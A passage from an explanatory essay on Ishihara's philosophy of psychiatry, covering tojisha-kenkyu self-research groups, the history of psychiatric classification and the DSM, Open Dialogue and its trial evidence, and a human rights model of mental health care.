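The wider types follow from Ishihara's view of what makes an experience pathological. An obsession counts as an illness because it causes trouble, which usually involves other people. Parents who check the locks ten times a night with their son have their own experience of his obsession, which he cannot describe for them. Ishihara considered calling everyone in the community a tojisha but decided against it, because people who always have to think of themselves as tojisha differ from people who rarely do.

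The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a partner can access another person's experience. Historians use letters and diaries to work out how the world looked to people long dead, without building anything together with them. Ishihara allowed that researchers can investigate other people's experience through brain processes or behaviour, but he denied that such research is phenomenological, which comes close to making his claim true by definition. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a living partner can say when a description is wrong, and that a doctor who works without one may never discover the mistake.

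Work by Ayaya and Shinichiro Kumagaya, a researcher with cerebral palsy, supports Ishihara's view that understanding need not rest on resemblance. As Kono explained, they compared two conditions that medicine treats as unrelated. Ayaya notices very fine differences in her surroundings but has trouble extracting an overall pattern from them, and can be flooded with meaningless stimuli. The parts of Kumagaya's body move together too rigidly to respond to such details. From this contrast they concluded that feeling connected to the outside world requires enough freedom within the body to respond to differences and enough integration to pick out a whole. Kono called this "understanding through difference" because each learned from how the other differed. Both are unusually articulate, however, so the comparison does not show that the method would work with someone who can hardly speak about their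 experience.

Ishihara also wanted to change phenomenology itself. Husserl expected a few trained philosophers to grasp the universal structure of experience. The phenomenological psychiatrists, who described illness as a departure from that structure, still assumed it existed. Ishihara proposed that phenomenologists give up this assumption, start from the experiences of individuals, and work towards what is universal by comparing them.

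Yamori reported a remark by Kumagaya that shows how this happens. One person says "this happens to me", others answer "yes, that happens", and through such exchanges the group discovers and partly creates the similarity between its members' troubles. Kumagaya also warned that some participants press their own wording on others, as experts have always done. This is a difficulty for Ishihara, because a group can agree for bad reasons, and without a fixed structure to check against, it is hard to tell a universal feature of experience from the view of the most persuasive member.

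### The example of satorare

Ishihara only briefly mentioned *satorare*, the feeling that one's thoughts are reaching other people, but it is a good example of how the approaches differ. A man with this feeling might stop taking the train to work because he believes the other passengers can hear his thoughts.

Jaspers would ask for an exact description, such as whether the man hears his thoughts aloud or simply knows that others have them. He would name the experience precisely and look for how it could have grown out of the man's earlier life, perhaps out of shame. If he found no such connection, he would class the experience as beyond understanding and look for a cause in the brain.

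Binswanger would be more interested in how the man's relation to others has changed. People normally take it for granted that others can know their thoughts only from what they say and do. The man has lost this assurance, and Binswanger would probably describe the loss as a breakdown of the world the man shares with the passengers. He would also learn from it how much ordinary company depends on thoughts being private.

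A tojisha-kenkyu group would include other people with satorare. According to Ishihara, such groups discuss what their experiences have in common, what purposes the experiences serve and how to cope with them. The group might ask the man whether his satorare gets worse in a crowd or after a bad night, help him find a name for it, and plan an experiment for his next journey. In a community of the second type, his sister could also say what she noticed about the passengers and what it is like for her when he suddenly gets off.

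Of the three, the group gives the man the most help with catching the train. But it cannot find out what causes satorare, so Jaspers's question remains unanswered. Ishihara also did not explain what happens when people are supposed to adjust their realities to each other but those realities conflict. The passengers either hear the man's thoughts or they do not. He and his sister can disagree about this and still agree that the journey terrifies him, but it is unclear whether that agreement is enough for a common world.

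### People who do not notice that they differ

In a note to the article, Ishihara raised an objection to the definition of a phenomenological community. Members must be aware that they experience things differently, but at least some people with mental illness seem to lack this ability, so the definition excludes them again, much as Husserl did. Ishihara replied that tojisha-kenkyu can invite people into this kind of reflection and help them return to the common world, but he admitted that this does not solve the problem and said he would keep thinking about it.

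Ishihara returned to the subject from a historical angle in *共通感覚の欠如としての狂気* ("Madness as a lack of common sense", 2016), a paper on Immanuel Kant. In 1764 Kant still thought that philosophers might help to treat madness. Two years later, writing about the visionary Emanuel Swedenborg, Kant said he would not blame readers who sent such people to hospital and inquired no further. By 1798 he held that the one general sign of madness is the loss of common sense and its replacement by a stubborn private sense. On this view, people test whether their understanding is sound by comparing it with that of others, which the mad cannot do. Ishihara concluded that Kant's critical philosophy developed together with the exclusion of madness.

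The paper does not answer the objection and, if anything, makes it harder to answer. Kant's advice for rational discussion was to think for oneself, from the standpoint of others, and consistently. The first two rules are very close to "by oneself, together", and Kant's test of a sound mind is close to Ishihara's condition of membership.

Ayaya's work suggests a partial answer. Ayaya grew up constantly out of step with other people without knowing why, and observed that autistic people often cannot tell which part of ordinary communication is the obstacle. The University of Tokyo's *Why UTokyo?* contrasts the older tojisha movement, which declared that "we know ourselves best", with tojisha-kenkyu, which starts from the admission that "we do not know much about ourselves". If so, joining the community can make people aware of how they differ, and newcomers need only a sense that something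 is wrong. This would admit many of the people Ishihara was worried about, but not someone who is certain that everyone can hear his thoughts and sees nothing to investigate.

Ayaya also applied the demand for awareness to the majority. In what Ayaya called "social majority research", academics from several fields investigate the unwritten rules of ordinary conversation, starting from autistic people's everyday questions. Few people who follow these rules could state them, so many healthy people would not meet Ishihara's condition either. Failing to meet it harms them much less, because they are not hospitalised for taking their own experience for granted.

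### Books, robots and later research

Ishihara worked with several of these people. In 2013 he edited *当事者研究の研究* ("Research on tojisha-kenkyu"), which opens with his 60-page account of the practice. Kono's chapter treats it as a kind of self-education, in which people learn to live with symptoms they cannot easily get rid of, and Ayaya's is about the sense of self. Ishihara, Kono and Mukaiyachi edited the 2016 book on psychiatry, to which Ayaya and Kumagaya contributed. *Learning from tojisha kenkyu* (2015), whose subtitle puts "patients" in quotation marks, is Ishihara's introduction to the practice for English-speaking readers, a 16-page chapter in an international collection on disability research.

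The research with Kumagaya also brought Ishihara back to the synthetic approach. According to KAKEN, Kumagaya led a project from 2012 to 2016 that used tojisha-kenkyu to develop a theory of developmental disorders. It belonged to a larger programme called "constructive developmental science", where "constructive" translates the same Japanese word as "synthetic" in Ishihara's work on robots. Kumagaya's project aimed to observe development from the inside, through the accounts of people with developmental disorders. Ayaya's account, for instance, contains a testable hypothesis that the lasting difficulty lies in combining signals from inside and outside the body into meaningful categories and turning these into action. Ayaya may be hungry, for example, without recognising the feeling as hunger.

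Ishihara had warned in Copenhagen that researchers using robots may favour theories engineers can implement, and first-person accounts of this kind could help with that danger. A robot that behaves like an autistic child does not show what the child experiences, but an autistic researcher can say where the model goes wrong. In Reykjavik in 2016, Ishihara argued similarly for using tojisha-kenkyu in neurophenomenology, which combines brain research with first-person reports.

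Kumagaya and Ayaya have since taken the practice beyond psychiatry. Kumagaya, Ayaya and Goldfarb (2026), in *Uncommon Sense*, presented it to an international psychiatric readership as a way to produce scientific knowledge jointly. Kumagaya Lab has also studied companies, disability support offices and government ministries, and found that teams feel safer and perform better when their leaders know themselves accurately. It is now testing whether tojisha-kenkyu can give leaders that self-knowledge. Like Ishihara's third type of community, these workplaces include people with no direct stake in mental illness. However, better teamwork would not show that the managers better understood what psychosis is like.

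## Dialogue before classification in psychiatry

Most people who take part in tojisha-kenkyu also see a psychiatrist, who usually starts by deciding which disorder they have. In *Philosophy of Mental Disorder: From Classification to Dialogue* (2018), Ishihara argued that psychiatrists should start with conversation instead and question what a diagnosis adds to it.

The book followed his 2012–15 project on the concept of mental illness. KAKEN's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* lists a budget of 16.9 million yen and nine collaborators, including psychiatrists, a historian and an anthropologist. In the final report, Ishihara explained that he thought the concept needed work because psychiatrists commonly said that mental illness has biological, psychological and social causes but had not made clear how these are connected. The American Psychiatric Association was also about to publish the fifth edition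 of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), with new criteria for many disorders. At the project's Tokyo conference in September 2013, Ishihara asked whether psychiatry could do without the term "mental disorder".

The project led to a three-volume series, *Philosophy of Psychiatry*, which Ishihara called the first of its kind in Japan. The first volume, *Seisinigaku No Kagaku To Tetsugaku* ("Science and Philosophy of Psychiatry") (Ishihara, Nobuhara and Itokawa, 2016), brings together philosophers writing on delusions and psychiatrists writing on schizophrenia, drugs and therapy. The second volume covers history and anthropology, and the third is the book on psychiatry and tojisha that Ishihara edited with Kono and Mukaiyachi.

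### The search for an objective classification

In his summary for the University of Tokyo's *Seishin-shogai o tetsugaku-suru* (2018), Ishihara wrote that psychiatrists have sought an objective classification since their field began and have not found one. In the first part of the book, he traced how philosophers from the Stoics to Kant defined madness and how doctors then took over the task. Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician, thought that diseases fall into species, as plants do. Bacteriologists later gave this idea a firm basis for infections, because each has its own germ. Emil Kraepelin, whose textbooks shaped psychiatric diagnosis around 1900, grouped patients by how their illness developed and ended, and assumed a distinct disease process behind each group.

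Nobody has found a cause comparable to a germ for most of Kraepelin's groups. When researchers did find one, as with syphilis of the brain, the illness largely moved to other medical specialties. The subtitle of Ishihara's chapter asks why psychiatry is always "undeveloped". This history suggests it is because psychiatrists adopted a standard that other branches of medicine could meet but psychiatry could not.

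The second part of the book covers modern classifications, mainly the DSM and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*. Psychiatrists using the early editions of the DSM often disagreed about which disorder a patient had, so the third edition (1980) listed observable symptoms and mostly left out causes. Ishihara had written a chapter on the DSM and the medical model for a 2013 collection, and in the 2018 book he distinguished two versions of that model. The neo-Kraepelinians, American psychiatrists who wanted to revive Kraepelin's approach, had a "potentially" biological model, since they expected research to find the causes later. Robert Spitzer, who led the third edition, had a non-biological model, in which a condition could be a medical disorder because of the distress or disability it involved, whether or not anyone knew of a fault in the brain.

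Spitzer developed this definition during the dispute over homosexuality, which the American association removed from its list of disorders in 1973. Many gay people were neither distressed nor disabled by their orientation, so by his definition they were not ill. The dispute, to which Ishihara devoted a chapter, only partly supports his view. Psychiatrists changed the list after gay activists forced them to listen, but they needed a better definition of disorder to justify the change. The renaming of schizophrenia in Japan, which Ishihara discussed in a 2015 article on stigma, is a similar case. In 2002 the country's psychiatric society dropped a name that meant roughly "split-mind disease" after patients' families had asked for a new one.

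Spitzer's approach did not settle the matter either. The DSM's fifth edition (2013) moved some way towards grading conditions by degree. The US National Institute of Mental Health had already begun the Research Domain Criteria project in 2009, which organises research around functions such as fear or memory rather than the DSM's categories.

Philosophers have tried to say what a correct classification must capture. Some have proposed that mental disorders are natural kinds, which, like gold, exist whether or not anyone names them. Richard Boyd's looser version requires only a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", in which a mental mechanism fails to do what evolution shaped it to do and society judges the result harmful. In a 2014 paper, Ishihara found none of these approaches promising. He proposed that psychiatrists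 stop trying to classify disorders objectively and return to the original meaning of *Psychiaterie*, a word the German physician Johann Christian Reil coined in 1808 from the Greek for "soul" and "healing".

Psychiatrists have tried to classify mental disorders for two centuries without success, which is a good reason to stop expecting the next manual to succeed. This doesn't show that the categories are useless, because a rough category may still predict which drug will help. Ishihara's history better supports the claim that people in a crisis need help now, and that psychiatrists cannot make them wait for a classification that may never come.

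### Trieste, Western Lapland and Urakawa

In the third part of the book, Ishihara discussed community care and patients' own movements, starting with the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society of Victorian England. He had explained the alternative he favoured in a keynote lecture in Osaka on 21 March 2017. 山口 (2017) summarised the lecture in detail in *第40回臨床哲学研究会の概要*.

The lecture began with the word *tojisha*, which Japanese lawyers introduced in the Meiji era to translate the German *Partei*, a party to a lawsuit. Psychiatric patients long lacked the rights of a party, and Ishihara described the history of psychiatry as the story of how they win those rights back. He thought Japan had not got very far, since psychiatrists there still tend to treat people regardless of their wishes.

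Western countries began closing psychiatric beds in about 1950. Many discharged patients got too little care, and some became homeless. Trieste, an Italian city of about 250,000, replaced its mental hospital with local centres and a small unit in the general hospital, all under one department. Staff there focus on a person's problems more than on the diagnosis, keep the doors unlocked, respond at any hour and involve patients in planning services.

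Open Dialogue developed in Western Lapland, in northern Finland, from the 1980s. Clinicians at Keropudas Hospital, including the psychologist Jaakko Seikkula, had been using a form of family therapy from Milan, but disliked treating the family as something to be repaired. They began inviting families to a meeting before treatment started, and these meetings gradually became the treatment. Ishihara wrote about the hospital for a psychiatric nursing magazine in 2016, in a piece whose title means "The reflecting began without warning". In "reflecting", the professionals discuss their thoughts with one another while the family listens, and then the family responds.

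The approach has seven principles:

1. Immediate help: staff take calls around the clock and, if necessary, hold a meeting within 24 hours.
2. A social network perspective: relatives and others close to the person take part.
3. Flexibility and mobility: the team adapts to the person's needs and meets where the person prefers, often at home.
4. Responsibility: the first team to respond stays in charge of the treatment.
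5. Psychological continuity: the same team continues for as long as the person needs it.
6. Tolerance of uncertainty: nobody has to reach a conclusion quickly.
7. Dialogue: at least two therapists attend, and they try to bring out as many voices as possible.

The sixth principle matters most for Ishihara's argument. He told the audience that a diagnosis is partly a prediction, because staff use it to plan treatment. A team that starts from the person's problems gives up that guidance and doesn't know where the talk will lead. If a family spends a whole meeting quarrelling, the team leaves the quarrel unresolved and sets a date for the next meeting. But Finnish practice is less opposed to diagnosis than this may suggest. *Enhancing social cognition in psychosis*, an article on how Open Dialogue might help people with psychosis, describes the principle as allowing time before anyone commits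 to a *long-term* diagnosis or treatment.

Ishihara saw the main difference between Open Dialogue and tojisha-kenkyu as who runs them: professionals use Open Dialogue to support patients, whereas tojisha-kenkyu is by and for the patients themselves. He thought the Finnish methods would be hard to transfer directly to Urakawa, though groups there could adopt some of the ideas. Tojisha-kenkyu could in turn offer Trieste and Lapland a network in which patients study their troubles with one another, which both places still lacked.

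One listener worried that Open Dialogue might become coercive in Japan, as family therapy had. Ishihara agreed that it could. He said it works in Finland because the staff stay for years and have the same training, and that dialogue can turn violent without these conditions. He therefore insisted that Open Dialogue is a system of local care as well as a skill. This makes his proposal harder to carry out than the book's subtitle suggests, because hospitals would have to keep their nurses, which is harder than training them.

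### Anti-psychiatry and the listening doctor

Phenomenological psychiatrists also talked with their patients at length, so Ishihara had to explain why this was not already dialogue. In the abstract of a 2019 paper, he repeated his criticism that these psychiatrists fail to grasp what patients experience. He added that their psychiatry can oppress patients because it pays little attention to how the doctor's behaviour affects them.

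The two charges are connected, because if a patient is guarded due to the doctor's power over him, a doctor who ignores that power will record the guardedness as a symptom. Ishihara took the point from anti-psychiatry, the movement of the 1960s and 1970s whose members accused psychiatrists of helping to produce and entrench the disorders they treated. Even unorthodox psychiatrists have kept their distance from it. In Ishihara's view, the practitioners of Open Dialogue and narrative therapy, which helps people retell their own story, accept that therapists can do this kind of harm and try to avoid it. Being aware of the danger doesn't remove it, and a Finnish team that meets a person at home still has power over them.

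### The evidence on Open Dialogue

In early results from Finland, 24% of patients relapsed with Open Dialogue and 71% with conventional treatment, according to National Elf Service's *Open Dialogue*, an overview of the research. Patients spent about 14 days in hospital with Open Dialogue, compared with 117 with conventional treatment, and over 70% returned to work or study. But the Finnish studies were small and did not assign patients to treatments at random. *Open Dialogue*, a review in the journal *Psychiatric Services*, found few good-quality studies. It cited an earlier survey of 33 studies, most of them small and qualitative, in which patients and staff generally welcomed the approach but some families found the meetings confusing.

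Later studies elsewhere were encouraging but had similar limits. An Italian study followed 58 people for a year and reported better wellbeing and fewer hospital stays, according to the editorial *Open Dialogue around the world*. A Danish study of past records linked the approach to fewer emergency psychiatric consultations. *Possible influence of reflecting on the tense of the client's utterances*, a 2026 paper from Japan, cites the Danish result and describes Open Dialogue as still at an early stage in Japan.

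The first large randomised trial of Open Dialogue, ODDESSI, came out in *The Lancet Psychiatry* on 26 August 2026. Stephen Pilling and colleagues compared it with usual care for 494 people who had come to English mental health services in crisis. Open Dialogue did not lengthen the time to relapse among people who had recovered, which was the trial's main outcome.

Several secondary results favoured Open Dialogue. NELFT's *New approach to mental health care reduces hospital admissions*, from the London health trust that sponsored the trial, reports that people in the Open Dialogue group were over three times more likely to avoid psychiatric hospital for the whole two years. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Open Dialogue Implementation Programme* expresses this result as odds, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. If 75 people in 100 would have stayed out of hospital anyway, tripling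 the odds raises the number to 90. The college also reports 54% less hospital use, half the chance of referral to a crisis service, and better quality of life and satisfaction. The college has an interest in the result, because it is helping to spread the approach with the organisation that trained the trial's staff.

Sameer Jauhar, a psychiatrist at Imperial College London, set out the main objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a randomised controlled trial of Open Dialogue*. Staff and patients knew who was getting each treatment, and this can influence admission decisions and satisfaction ratings. The researchers did not correct for testing many outcomes. Fewer than 30% of participants had a diagnosis of psychosis or bipolar disorder, although Open Dialogue was developed for psychosis. The drop in admissions was concentrated in the first 14 days, so it may have come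 from the team's decisions about who went into hospital rather than from therapy.

That last objection counts less against Ishihara than against people who regard Open Dialogue as a talking cure. If it is a system of care, as he said in Osaka, then a team that arrives within a day and keeps someone at home is doing what he recommended. He also said there that helping people to tell their story can repair their social relations, which a hospital cuts when nobody in it will listen to them. The trial found no significant improvement in the size or quality of participants' social networks, which counts more heavily against him. Because the trial compared whole services, it cannot show whether delaying a diagnosis helps in itself.

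### Whether a diagnosis can start the conversation

UTCP held a public discussion of Ishihara's book in January 2019, with the psychiatrist Shunsuke Takagi as commentator. Sakakibara (2020) made the most developed criticism of the book in *Classification and dialogue*. Sakakibara read the book as predicting that dialogue will replace classification, and argued that classification both helps and harms the people classified and will remain the starting point of the dialogue.

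The argument uses the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. Fricker described two forms: in one, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should, and in the other, people cannot make sense of their own experience because their society has no concept for it. A psychiatric diagnosis can add to the first injustice and relieve the second. For example, nobody may believe a woman labelled schizophrenic when she complains about a neighbour. Someone diagnosed with autism at 30, however, may at last have a word for a lifetime of misunderstandings and a way to find people with similar experiences.

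In his summary of the book, also from 2020, Ishihara does not mention the criticism, but he takes a milder position than the one Sakakibara attacked. He writes that classification should not have priority and that its significance within the dialogue should be questioned, which leaves room for diagnosis.

A made-up case shows why the difference matters. A woman of 24 stops going to her job at a bakery because she hears her colleagues insulting her through the wall of her flat. She cannot sleep and will soon be unable to pay her rent. A doctor diagnoses schizophrenia and prescribes a drug that makes the voices quieter. The diagnosis also goes on the certificate she needs to claim a disability pension. At later appointments she tries to explain that one of the colleagues really did bully her. The doctor takes this for a delusion and raises the dose, and her mother stops asking about the bakery.

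If dialogue replaced classification, someone might hear about the bully, but she would have no certificate and perhaps the wrong drug. An antidepressant given alone can trigger mania in a person with bipolar disorder, so it matters which illness the doctor suspects. The milder position serves her better. At a meeting with her and her mother, the doctor could explain that the pension office requires a diagnosis, say which one seems most likely and how uncertain it is, and add that a diagnosis does not settle what happened at the bakery. She would get her diagnosis early, as Sakakibara expects, and the others would have to keep listening.

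Better conversation cannot remove a patient's reason to describe herself in the terms the pension form requires. The doctor who invites her to speak freely also signs the certificate, and she may lose the pension at renewal if she says she feels well. To change that, the authorities would have to stop making support depend on a diagnosis, which is a question of law and welfare more than of how psychiatrists talk.

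### Towards a human rights model

Ishihara's next large project, on dialogue in therapy and other services (2019–23), produced two volumes on Open Dialogue in 2022. He edited them with Tamaki Saito, a psychiatrist who did much to make the approach known in Japan. One covers the practice of Open Dialogue and the mental health system, and the other covers its philosophy. The philosopher of education Yosuke Tsuchiya (2023) reviewed the second and advised newcomers to read Saito's introduction first, because the book assumes that readers know the practice and looks for the origins of its ideas.

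In 2022–24 Ishihara led a project on the "knowledge framework" of mental disorder, whose title refers to "domain pluralism" and an "interactive model". In it he returned to a problem he had named ten years earlier, that psychiatrists list biological, psychological and social causes without explaining how they affect one another. The keywords under his name in KAKEN include George Devereux, a founder of the psychiatric study of cultures, who called schizophrenia the "ethnic psychosis" of the West. They also include the Power Threat Meaning Framework, which British psychologists published in 2018 as an alternative to diagnosis. Its users ask what has happened to a person, how it affected them, what sense they made of it and what they had to do to survive.

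His current project (2025–27) examines the conceptual foundations of a human rights model of mental health care. The phrase comes from work on the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. On a medical model, disability is a fault in the person to be treated, while on a social model it results from barriers that society has built. On the human rights model, people have the same rights as everyone else whatever the cause of their disability, including the rights to refuse treatment and to receive support. In 2022, the UN committee that monitors the convention urged Japan to repeal the laws that allow hospitals to hold people against their will because of an impairment. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on community mental health services also centred on rights and listed Open Dialogue as an example of good practice.

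Ishihara's keywords also include "perceived impairment" and "depathologisation". The first covers people whom others treat as impaired, whether or not they are, so it allows someone to be protected from discrimination without first deciding whether she is ill. Support is harder to separate from classification. The woman from the bakery could claim help with her rent because she cannot work, whatever the reason, but an official would still need categories to decide who counts as unable to work.
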